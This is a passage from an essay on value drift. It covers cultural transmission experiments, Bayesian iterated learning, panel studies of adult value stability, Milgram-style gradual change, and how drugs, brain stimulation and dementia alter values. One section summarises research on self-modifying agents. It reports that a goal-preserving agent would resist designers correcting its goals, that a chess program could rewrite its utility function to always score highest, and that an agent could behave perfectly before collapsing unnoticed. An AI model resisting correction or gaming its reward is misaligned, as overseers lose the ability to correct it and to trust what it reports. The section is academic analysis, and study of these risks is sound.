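The numbers are average estimates in inches. If we take the average of the groups without helpers, about 4.75 inches, as the set point, the 12-inch groups carried over about 88 per cent of their deviation from one generation to the next, and the 18-inch groups about 77 per cent. This is close to the self-correcting pattern, except that the pull seems to have been stronger on the more extreme tradition. If both had carried over the same share, the 18-inch groups would have stayed above the 12-inch groups, but by the fourth generation they had fallen below them. With only two groups in each condition, some of the difference may be chance.

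The pull also depends on having something easier or more natural to return to. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan, in which three people had to name numbers that added up to a target without consulting one another. The experimenters taught the first members a procedure, then replaced them one at a time over eleven generations. Groups that started with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation, while those that started with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures would have worked just as well.

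None of these participants had much at stake. MacNeil and Sherif note that attitudes to politics and religion, which matter far more to people, can last for generations even after they no longer suit the circumstances. But the experiments show that a custom can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Similarly, American soldiers before the Second World War addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"), but a year into the war only a few old-timers still did.

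### What learners bring with them

In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a more general result about chains of Bayesian learners, who start with assumptions about what is likely (a prior) and revise them by the rules of probability when they see evidence. Each learner forms a view from the previous one's behaviour, then teaches the next. They proved that in the long run such a chain comes to reflect the learners' prior, whatever the first teacher believed.

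Suppose there are two customs, A and B, and every learner begins 70 per cent confident that a teacher follows A. The teacher gives one demonstration, which fits the teacher's own custom 80 per cent of the time. The learner works out the new odds and picks a custom at random according to them. If everyone in the first generation follows B, the share who follow A in the next four generations will be about 48, 63, 68 and 69 per cent. It then settles at 70 per cent, as it would have if everyone had started with A. More demonstrations per learner would slow the process without changing the final share.

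The result assumes that all the learners share the same prior, each learns only from the generation before, no demonstration is conclusive, and learners choose in proportion to the odds. If they always choose the likelier custom instead, one demonstration is enough to determine their choice in this example, and the chain ends up evenly divided between A and B. If the prior for A is 85 per cent under the same rule, A remains likelier even after a demonstration of B, so everyone follows A from the second generation on.

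Experiments with people have had broadly similar results. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) review studies in which information drifted towards gender stereotypes and other existing biases as people passed it along a chain (*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*). They trace the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 had English participants retell Native American folk tales from memory. The stories became shorter, and participants left out supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced them with more familiar ones. These studies mostly concern memory and belief, but if values spread in the same way, a founder's values would matter less in the long run than the assumptions each newcomer brings.

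Small biases can also turn one kind of rule into another. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants about an imaginary island where certain berries are poisonous to creatures called Glerks. The participants wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and the next participants learned about the island only from these summaries. Over four generations, more and more summaries gave the instruction without the reason. The same happened in four similar scenarios, such as one about swimming in dangerous rivers. The original texts mentioned neither a ban nor a punishment. Yet averaged over all five scenarios, agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 on a six-point scale, among people who had read only the original text, to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to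 3.82.

Four generations are too few to tell whether this is a series of steps in one direction, although it looks like one. The ratings can't go above six, and they might have levelled off before that, at the level learners tend to assume when an order comes without a reason. A self-correcting series that starts far from its set point also moves in one direction at first.

There may be more than one set point. In another of Henrich and Boyd's models, which McElreath and Henrich also describe, learners' biases pull strongly towards any of several versions of a custom, and most people end up close to one of them. Selection still matters when these biases are strong, because even a weak tendency to imitate successful people can decide which version eventually prevails.

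### An agent that chooses its successor

Omohundro expects an agent that can rewrite itself to protect its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this claim. In its model, the agent picks both an action and the policy that will choose its next action. The agent's utility function scores how well things are going at each step, from 0 to 1. Each step counts only γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

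The agent is safe if it always makes the best choice, foresees how any change to itself would affect its later choices, and judges the results by its current utility function. Its beliefs and utility function must also not depend directly on the modifications themselves. Every policy it adopts then serves the original utility function as well as the first policy would have. Choosing a worse successor would be a bad choice, so the agent never does it. Each successor therefore chooses as well as the last, and the same argument applies at the next step. Gandhi got into trouble because he considered only the next pill, whereas this agent would count the whole series as a consequence of the first.

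An agent can go badly wrong if it doesn't foresee how modifying itself will affect its later choices, or if it doesn't judge the future by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug through which it can replace its utility function with one that always gives the top score. If the program judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, it makes the switch and no longer has a reason to play well. If it doesn't account for the effect of self-modification on its later choices, it is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. An agent that foresees these effects and judges them by its current goals is safe from both problems, but it will resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goals and later try to correct them.

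Perfect choice is a great deal to ask, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens without it. They considered an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε in expected future value, counted from the start. Take ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The most that the agent could ever expect is a score of 1 at every step, which with discounting adds up to

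1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10

so at the start its choices cost it at most a thousandth of that.

Now suppose that by step t the agent has turned itself into something that will lose an amount L of the value still to come. Seen from the start, that loss is t − 1 steps away, so it counts for only γ^(t−1) × L. The agent keeps within its limit as long as this is no more than ε, which means that L can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). No agent can lose more than everything, so the largest possible loss at step t is

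min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.0 |
| 66 | 9.4 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

Making the agent ten times more accurate at the start delays when it can reach the ceiling by only about 22 steps. Making it more patient helps more. If γ is 0.99, the ceiling rises to 100, but with ε at 0.01 the agent can't reach it until about step 917.

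To show that losses can come close to this limit, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does everything right up to a certain step and everything wrong from then on. With the numbers above, it behaves perfectly for 66 steps, so an observer would see nothing wrong, and it scores nothing from the 67th onwards. Measured from the start, discounting reduces the loss from this collapse to less than 0.01. The loss in the table grows because the collapse comes nearer, not because the agent gets a little worse at every step.

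Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent always makes the best choice given its beliefs, but the probabilities it gives to events are off by up to 0.01 at each step. It might think a bridge slightly safer than it is. It has no reason to adopt a policy that is worse by its own beliefs, so its later selves keep choosing what is best according to the same slightly wrong beliefs. With γ at 0.9, it can lose up to about 1.65 of the 10, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Slight errors in an agent's utility function or discount factor don't grow either. Until about step 50, though, wrong beliefs of this size could lead to a larger loss than the decision errors in the table.

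The growing bound is the most that any agent within the limit could lose, rather than a forecast, and it doesn't show how many agents would lose that much. Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly, but they study the worst case because it determines which guarantees are possible. Their model leaves out some protections, since the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and nobody corrects it. It also requires only the first version to meet the limit ε. If every later version also had to come within ε of the best choice, counted from its own step, the loss would never exceed ε. But real agents may make errors larger than any limit set in a model. Tětek and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed limit with a probability for errors of each size, which would come closer to a forecast.

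### Telling the patterns apart

We can't tell from one step which pattern a real case follows, since all three patterns in the first table begin with a step of 0.1. To tell them apart, we need to measure the distance from the same starting point at several later times. Between steps 25 and 100, the distance grows from 2.5 to 10 under directed change and from a typical 0.5 to 1 under random change, while in the self-correcting series it stays near 0.23.

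A single series of measurements is seldom enough to tell random change from a steady push, because random steps can wander in one direction for a long time. Across many people or groups, random steps scatter values around an unchanged average, while a shared push moves the average. We also have to know who learned from whom to separate selection from changes in copying. If average regard for tradition is falling in a village, children may be misunderstanding their elders, or few children may be imitating the traditional elders.

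The weaker the pull, the longer we need to watch. If 90 per cent of a deviation carries over at each step, half of it is gone after about seven steps, but if 99 per cent carries over, that takes about 69 steps. A quicker test is to displace a value and see whether it returns, as the laboratory experiments did with estimates of the light's movement. Researchers can't do that to a whole society, but a war or a recession may displace its values. If they later return to their old level, something is pulling them back.

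Measurement error can also look like a pull. Someone who gives an unusually high answer because she is in a good mood will probably give a lower one next time, even if her values haven't changed. In the Dutch survey by Leijen and colleagues, the correlation between people's first and later answers about hedonism fell by half in the first year but only a little further in the next eleven. If half of each difference between people had disappeared every year, the correlation would have been close to zero by the end. The figures fit much better if the answers are noisy and nearly 99 per cent of each difference in values carries over from one year to the next. A study of how fast people's values change needs at least three surveys, because measurement error and real change can look the same in two.

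## How stable are a person's values, and do people notice them change?

Most adults' values change very little from one year to the next, but small shifts can add up to a large change over decades, and people tend to underestimate how much their values will change. Much of the evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions several times over months or years. These studies can show how far someone's values have moved but not whether she would endorse the move, so they can't distinguish value drift from other changes in values.

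### Following the same adults for years

Most panel studies of values build on Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Tradition, conformity and security (together called conservation) lie opposite self-direction and stimulation (openness to change). Power and achievement (self-enhancement) lie opposite benevolence and universalism (self-transcendence). Universalism means concern for all people and for nature. Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. In one survey based on the theory, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people who care about different things and rate how much each person is like them. Researchers usually work with relative scores, which show how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values.

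People's values also tend to change in the pattern this circle predicts. *The Structure of Value Change*, which combines four panel studies from different countries, found that conflicting values move in opposite directions and compatible values move together. Someone who comes to care more about security will probably care less about excitement. Relative scores produce some opposite movement automatically, since one value can't rise unless others fall, but that wouldn't explain why it is the conflicting values that move in opposite directions.

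The best panel studies differ in whom they followed and for how long. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed people in their twenties three times over eight years. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) used a large national sample but covered only three years. The Dutch study by Leijen and colleagues covered twelve years.

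| Study | People | Interval | Average rank-order stability | Gained importance | Lost importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270, aged 20–28 | 4 years, then 4 more | 0.69, then 0.77 | conservation, self-transcendence, power | achievement |
| Milfont and colleagues | 3,962, aged 25–75 | 3 years | described as high | conservation, self-transcendence | openness to change |
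| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599, aged 16–84 | 12 years | 0.44 | security, universalism | stimulation |

The Dutch figure is lower than the others, probably in large part because of measurement noise. Leijen and colleagues reconstructed Schwartz's values from an older questionnaire, with only one item each for power ("social recognition") and stimulation ("an exciting life"). After one year, the average correlation across all the values was already down to 0.53, and the correlation for hedonism was similar. Without that noise, about 98 per cent of each difference between people would carry over from year to year, and the correlation over the twelve years would be about 0.8.

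Losing 2 per cent a year is hard to notice, but over fifty years it would bring the correlation down to about 0.43. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) measured change over the same span in personality traits, which are related to values but distinct from them. It compared 1,795 Americans' traits in adolescence with their traits fifty years later and found an average correlation of 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. How conscientious people are compared with their classmates therefore only weakly predicts how they will compare fifty years later.

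Values change fastest in the young. In the study by Vecchione and colleagues, participants' values were more stable over the second four years than over the first. For three quarters of them, the rankings of their own values at the start and end of the interval correlated above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second. In the Dutch panel, the youngest group, whose average age was 21 at the start, had a rank-order stability of 0.34 over the twelve years, compared with 0.47 for people born between 1946 and 1964. Among the 465 high-school students in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, most of them boys, power over others and care for nature became more important between ages 15 and 18, while benevolence, hedonism and stimulation became less important.

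Some of this change makes the young more like their elders. At the start of the Dutch study, the youngest group valued stimulation far more than the oldest did, but Leijen and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the gap had closed twelve years later. The youngest group also valued hedonism more, and that gap stayed open. People therefore seem to lose their love of excitement as they age, but this generation may keep its love of comfort and pleasure. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed eleven years of the same panel and found few differences between generations, so even with good data it is hard to separate the effects of age from those of birth year.

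But values keep changing after thirty. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that universalism becomes relatively more important throughout life, and that unemployment and national income affect what people value. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reviews German surveys from the early 1990s, which found that people cared most about marriage and children at around thirty and less by sixty. In later surveys, the importance of family stayed fairly level after thirty, while career success mattered less and less with age. In Milfont and colleagues' sample, women's regard for conservation values was most stable at fifty and became less stable afterwards.

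Holding a value sometimes makes a person more likely to change further in the same direction. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a study that surveyed English police trainees before their training and again nine months later. The study found signs that trainees who already placed more importance on certain values were more likely to develop them further. People who value order might join the police and come to value it more, much as each pill makes Gandhi more willing to take the next.

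Panel studies probably overstate stability somewhat, because people drop out. Of the 6,700 people who answered the Dutch questions about values in 2008, only 1,599 answered in all seven rounds. Those 1,599 were on average almost four years older than the full group and a little better educated. People who divorce, emigrate or join a commune are presumably more likely to stop filling in a survey, and their values may also change the most.

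### Settled views and changed minds

A person who gives a new answer to a survey question may have changed her mind, or she may go back to her old answer next time. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) presents a way to tell these apart, which requires three surveys. Suppose Ruth rates her agreement with a statement at 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, both answers are equally good evidence of that view, so the best guess for the third survey is 3. If she has changed her mind, the first answer is out of date and the best guess is 4.

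For a whole sample, the expected third answer is

α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The number to watch is φ. It is 0.5 if people have settled views, and rises towards 1 if they update their views and keep the changes.

Updating is drift without a set point, since each answer becomes the starting point for the next. Settled views are an extreme case of drift with a set point, in which each person has her own and has returned to it by the next survey, two years later. If the return took ten years, it would look partly like updating in this test.

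Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels from 2006 to 2014. They found no sign of updating on 75 of the questions, about 40 per cent, and for most of the rest φ was only slightly above 0.5. For example, 2,259 people said in three surveys whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and the second. If all 257 had merely wavered, about 129 would have given the new answer again in the third, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

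That is a cautious count. Everyone who had really changed their mind would keep the new answer, but so would half of those who had wavered, by chance. Of the 147 people who kept it, about 110 would therefore be half of the 220 who had wavered. The other 37 or so must have changed their minds, but they are less than 2 per cent of the sample.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating in years when the issue was constantly in the news and many politicians changed their position. Public opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted, but few individuals seem to have changed their minds, so most of the shift came from cohort replacement. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all. It was 0.95 in the panel that began in 2008, when the president changed between the first two surveys, but only 0.57 in the panel that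 ran entirely under one president. Many respondents were presumably judging a new government by the same values as before.

Younger adults updated more on some questions. Kiley and Vaisey found that people up to thirty made lasting changes in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves, but found no sign of this in older people. On a few topics, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, older respondents updated more, perhaps because they had never needed an opinion before.

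The test can't detect a change that moves everybody equally, which is its most serious limit for studying value drift. If every American came to care slightly less about privacy each year, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay at 0.5. The test also covers only four years, and most of the questions concern attitudes or habits, which can change while values stay the same. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that values and attitudes are both fairly stable, and that values seem to influence attitudes more than the reverse, though the effects were small. Stable attitudes are therefore evidence of stable values, but not proof.

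Longer studies find more lasting change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) examined 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits from panel studies in five countries, some of which ran for decades. A model in which each person follows their own trend fitted best for 297 of the measures, while a model of settled views fitted best for 112. But the trends were slight. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues put the average change in Lersch's data at 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

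Someone who moved at that pace in the same direction for fifty years would go from the middle of the population to above about 64 per cent of it. If each decade's change went in a random direction, she would typically end up only about six percentile points from the middle. Most people would hardly notice either change from one year to the next. That pace is an average, though, and a few people change much more when they convert, radicalise or give up a lifelong cause.

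Edelmann and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement by measuring how much change matters instead of whether it happens. They took 609 questions from seven panels and separated lasting differences between people from lasting changes within them. For the typical question, changes during the study made up about 9 per cent of the two combined, and the share never exceeded 26 per cent. The changes were especially small for questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. In the American data, people with a college degree changed less than people without one on more than four fifths of the questions.

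Some of the other 91 per cent dates from adulthood, before the panels began. A woman who lost her faith at forty and joined a panel at forty-five counts as always having been secular, so these figures understate how much adult experience shapes people over a lifetime.

### Who leaves a cause

Counts of effective altruists seem to show much faster change. Marisa cites a rate of 40 to 50 per cent over five years, which would mean that 10 to 13 per cent of the remaining members left or cut back every year. Few of the attitudes that Kiley and Vaisey studied changed nearly as fast.

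Part of the difference is that the counts measure what people do. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in public behaviour, such as attending church or switching parties, last longer than changes in private opinion, because friends and institutions help keep them going. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see her next Sunday. An effective altruist who moves away from other members loses that kind of support.

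People also tend to join a movement when their enthusiasm is unusually high. Suppose a student's concern for distant strangers is normally 6 out of 10. After she reads a moving book it rises to 9, and within a month she signs a pledge to give. A year later her concern is back at 6 and she has stopped giving. A count of lapsed members would include her as a case of value drift, although her values have only returned to where they were before she read the book.

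Selection can bias the figures in either direction. A survey sent to current members misses most of those who left, which makes the movement look more stable than it is. An organiser who counts her acquaintances may make it look less stable, by assuming that people have given up when they have only stopped coming to events. The reasons for leaving are also uncertain, because Marisa's interviewees were talking partly about why they or others might withdraw in future, and people who have actually left might give different reasons.

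A better study would follow everyone who joined effective altruism in a given year, whether or not they stayed. It would measure values separately from donations and include similar people who never joined. Many students care less about changing the world at thirty than they did at twenty, so without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the change among members is related to effective altruism.

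### Do people see it coming?

In *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 answered questions about their personalities, values and preferences. As 80,000 Hours' *We change more than we expect* explains, half of them then answered as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the change that people of one age predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered. If thirty-year-olds predict correctly and forty-year-olds remember correctly, the two should match.

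Quoidbach and colleagues found that, at every age, people remembered changing more than younger people expected to change. Participants typically seemed to think they had changed a great deal but would now stay the same. They would also pay too much for a future chance to enjoy something they currently liked.

Memory is weak evidence for this conclusion. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had not measured actual change. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, perhaps because they like to think they have grown, their predictions about future change could still be right.

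The journalist David Berreby reports another problem, raised by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, which is that a person may expect to change without knowing how. Suppose she has a favourite food, band, hobby, friend and holiday, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being replaced within ten years. Her best prediction for each is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, and on average 1.5 of them will. Ten years later she will probably remember changes that she was right not to predict individually. According to Berreby, only the personality study, which directly compared estimates of past and future change, avoids this problem.

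*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* later compared people's predictions and memories of change in their personality, values and performance with what actually happened. People underestimated the size of their changes both in advance and in retrospect. This answers part of Jarrett's objection, since memory erred in the same direction as prediction. When looking ahead, people mainly overlooked changes for the worse, but their memories of getting better and getting worse were more balanced.

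The gap may still be smaller than it looks, because noise in people's answers can be mistaken for change. If each answer is typically off by 0.5 points, two answers from someone who hasn't changed will typically differ by about 0.7. A correct forecast of no change would then look like an underestimate.

Averages can also make people seem to have expected too much change when they expected too little. Other psychologists compared predicted and reported life satisfaction in a long-running American survey, and concluded that most people had either been accurate or expected too much change. The original team replied that these critics had analysed changes in the average. Suppose everyone expects their satisfaction to rise by half a point, but half of them rise by two points and the rest fall by two. The average doesn't move, even though each person changed four times as much as expected.

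People probably do underestimate how much they will change, but we can't tell by how much from the original study. Their failure to expect changes for the worse matters most for value drift, because those are the changes they would want to prevent. Someone who expects only to improve has no reason to do what Gandhi did and set a limit in advance.

### Small steps in the laboratory

If people often miss change that happens over ten years, they might also miss change that happens within an hour. The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments with small steps at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The shocks were fake and the man was acting, but the volunteers didn't know this. In the first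 published version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

The small increments in Milgram's experiments may have made people more likely to obey. A man who has just given a 300-volt shock can hardly call 315 volts wrong without admitting that 300 was wrong too. But every volunteer was given the same gradual increases, so the result alone doesn't show how many would have obeyed if the experimenter had asked for 450 volts at once. The points at which people stopped suggest that the size of the steps wasn't all that mattered. In 2008 Dominic Packer reviewed data from several of Milgram's experiments and found that refusals were most common at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let go. That step was no bigger than the others in volts, but it gave people a new reason to stop. When Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, he ended it at that point, and 70 per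 cent of his participants were ready to go on.

Most of Milgram's volunteers still seemed to care about the victim. Many sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter while they kept pressing the switches. Their distress suggests that their values stayed the same even though their conduct changed a great deal in less than an hour.

In 2015, David Welsh and colleagues compared gradual and sudden temptation more directly, in experiments where people could earn money by cheating over several rounds. Participants ended up cheating more when the temptation grew step by step than when it came all at once. The researchers attributed this partly to moral disengagement, meaning that people found ways to excuse their cheating. But someone who had stopped valuing honesty wouldn't need an excuse. These participants seem instead to have become able to cheat more while still thinking of themselves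 as honest. The experiments can't show whether that change lasts, since they involved only a few rounds of a game for small sums.

Standards can also shift when nobody is tempted. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people looked at hundreds of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some dots blue they had earlier called purple. Participants who judged faces began to see neutral ones as threatening once threatening faces became rare. When clearly unethical proposals for scientific studies became less common, people rejected more of the harmless ones. In the experiments with dots, the shift occurred even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to be consistent.

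The people who judged the proposals presumably cared about ethics as much at the end as at the beginning, but without noticing, they came to count more proposals as unethical. In effect, they judged each proposal against the ones they had seen recently, so their standard became stricter as unethical proposals became rarer. In a workplace where fraud gradually became more common, the same tendency could make people more lenient.

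This kind of change could still affect values in the long run. A manager who excuses slightly more dishonesty each year may eventually stop minding it at all. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this. To show that small steps had changed someone's values, researchers would have to ask her how much honesty mattered to her months later, with no experimenter in the room and no money at stake.

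## What happens to values when the brain is altered?

Drugs, electrodes and disease can change a person's behaviour within weeks or even hours, while the ordinary changes of adult life add up over decades. Doctors often know roughly what happened to the brain and when, so they can look for changes that follow. But they mostly record behaviour, and a patient who acts differently doesn't necessarily have different values.

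### Single doses

In an experiment that Molly Crockett and colleagues published in 2015, healthy volunteers could give up money to spare themselves or a stranger painful electric shocks. Those given a placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. Those given one dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, gave up about 60 pence for themselves and 73 pence for the stranger. Those given one dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, gave up about 35 pence in both cases.

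Levodopa seems to have removed the extra weight people gave to a stranger's pain. The researchers assigned the drugs at random, so they probably caused these differences. But the experiment measured choices only while the drugs were active. Also, the price someone sets may reflect how bad a choice feels at that moment rather than how much they value other people's welfare.

The effects of psychedelics can last longer. In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues reported on a survey of people before and after they took psychedelics, in many cases at ceremonies. Their beliefs moved away from materialism, the view that everything is physical, and towards the view that all things have some kind of mind. Most of these shifts were still present six months later. A randomised depression trial that compared psilocybin (the active substance in magic mushrooms) with an antidepressant also supported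 this effect.

Someone can change their beliefs about what the world is like and still care about the same things. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues found that people attributed minds to more things after a psychedelic experience, but that believers and atheists mostly stayed as they were. The evidence that psychedelics change values is weaker. In 2018 Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported that patients with depression became less authoritarian and felt closer to nature after taking psilocybin, but they compared only seven patients with seven healthy people, and recovery from depression could have caused the change. Even in randomised trials, most participants can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so those who expect it to transform them may report that it did.

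### Compulsions under dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, which the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. Many patients take levodopa or dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some then begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, behaviours that doctors call impulse control disorders.

Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found impulse control disorders in 15.4 per cent of 253 patients in Luxembourg who took agonists and in 6.9 per cent of 217 who didn't. If the groups were otherwise alike, the agonists would account for slightly over half of the cases among users, but nobody assigned the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed. The risk rose with the dose of agonist in a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s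 disease with impulse control disorders*, which found these disorders in 12.7 per cent of patients and 1.6 per cent of people without Parkinson's. In Hong Kong, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease*, found a lower risk with the agonist bromocriptine than with two others, pramipexole and ropinirole.

Estimates of how common impulse control disorders are in Parkinson's disease vary widely. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found only 9 cases among 217 patients in Shanghai, where a specialist interviewed anyone who seemed to have a disorder. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* reports symptoms in 42 of 90 patients in southern Brazil, but it relied on a questionnaire, which will pick up milder cases.

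Estimates also depend on whether researchers count everyone who has a disorder on a given day or everyone who develops one over several years. The share who have a disorder can stay steady despite many new cases if other patients recover. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* draws on the ICARUS study, in which the share of patients with a disorder stayed between 26.5 and 29.3 per cent for two years. It also cites a small study in which 39.1 per cent developed one over time. In a larger French study that Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues published in 2018, about 46 per cent of patients who started without a disorder developed one within five years. The figure was about 52 per cent for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12 per cent for the others.

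The change can be quick. In 2005 Leann Dodd and colleagues described eleven patients who had become compulsive gamblers on agonists, seven of them within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose. The change can often be reversed. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found most compulsive behaviours more common among people taking agonists than among those who had stopped. This is consistent with recovery, but the survey didn't follow the same people before and after they stopped. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on how often patients recover. Some patients have withdrawal symptoms when they try to stop.

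Suppose a retired teacher who had never gambled loses her savings on slot machines while taking a dopamine agonist. If she hates what she is doing and begs her doctor for help, she has a strong new desire that conflicts with her values. If she comes to think that gambling is what makes life worth living, her values have changed. The surveys count both cases as the same disorder, but their questions are mostly about urges and loss of control, so they fit the first case better.

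### Electrodes

In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes send electric pulses into a chosen part of the brain. Surgeons use it mainly for Parkinson's and other movement disorders, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Doctors can turn the current down or off, which makes it easier to test whether the effects reverse.

Brain stimulation sometimes changes a person's preferences, including ones as minor as a taste in music. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash some months after he began deep brain stimulation. Whenever the stimulation stopped, he went back to his old favourites, and when it resumed, his taste for Cash returned.

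Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a harder case in 2004. Stimulation relieved a Dutch man's severe Parkinson's but made him manic, and he spent recklessly and ran up debts. His doctors couldn't find a setting that controlled his movements without the mania, so they switched the device off and asked him whether he wanted to live in a nursing home, calm but bedridden, or in a psychiatric hospital, mobile but manic. He chose the hospital. He may have cared more about moving than about staying the man he was, and the choice wasn't a result of the mania, since he made it without stimulation.

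In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose electrode, implanted to relieve chronic pain, also gave her erotic sensations. She used it all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She could see what was happening but couldn't control it. At times she begged a relative to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back soon afterwards.

It is unclear how often deep brain stimulation changes personality or identity. When Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients before and after surgery, some said they no longer felt like themselves, although their movements had improved. In 2018, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues examined more than 1,500 articles and found very few original studies behind the claim that stimulation causes such changes, though ethicists have often treated them as an established danger.

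Comparisons of patients before and after surgery are also hard to interpret, because doctors usually reduce the patient's dopamine drugs once the electrodes work. The lower dose may itself make a patient lose interest in things or stop gambling. In EARLYSTIM, a randomised trial with 251 patients, those who had stimulation as well as drugs showed less compulsive and overexcited behaviour after two years than those on drugs alone. For some patients, then, surgery may undo a change that the drugs caused. The individual cases show that stimulation can alter what someone wants, but not that it usually alters their values.

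### Frontotemporal dementia

Disease can have much larger effects. In the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, brain tissue wastes away behind the forehead and at the sides of the head. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, about half of patients with frontotemporal dementia behave in sociopathic ways, and many break social and moral rules early in the illness, while their memory is still fairly good. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, found that patients with the behavioural form show less empathy and have trouble taking intentions into account. They often treat accidental harm as deliberate, and failed attempts to hurt someone as acceptable.

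Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked whether such changes make patients seem like different people. They recruited 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) (Association for Psychological Science, *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*). The relatives reported how the patient had changed and how much he or she still seemed like the same person. Alzheimer's typically damages memory first, while ALS mainly attacks the nerve cells that control movement.

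Relatives perceived the greatest change in identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia. Across the three diseases studied, the loss of moral traits such as honesty and compassion was the strongest predictor of a patient no longer seeming like the same person. Memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. The relationship between patient and relative also suffered more when the patient seemed to have become someone else.

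All of this rests on what relatives remembered and felt. A woman whose husband has become cruel might say both that his morals have changed and that he is a stranger, because she is angry and hurt. ALS isn't a perfect comparison either. *Unraveling Moral Reasoning in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* suggests that some patients also judge moral situations differently, while the small study *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum* found that carers rated patients with ALS as kinder than before the illness. *The moral self and moral duties* raises the further difficulty that people may say someone is "not the same person" when they mean only that he is very unlike his old self. Strohminger and Nichols therefore tell us more about which changes matter to families than about what makes someone the same person.

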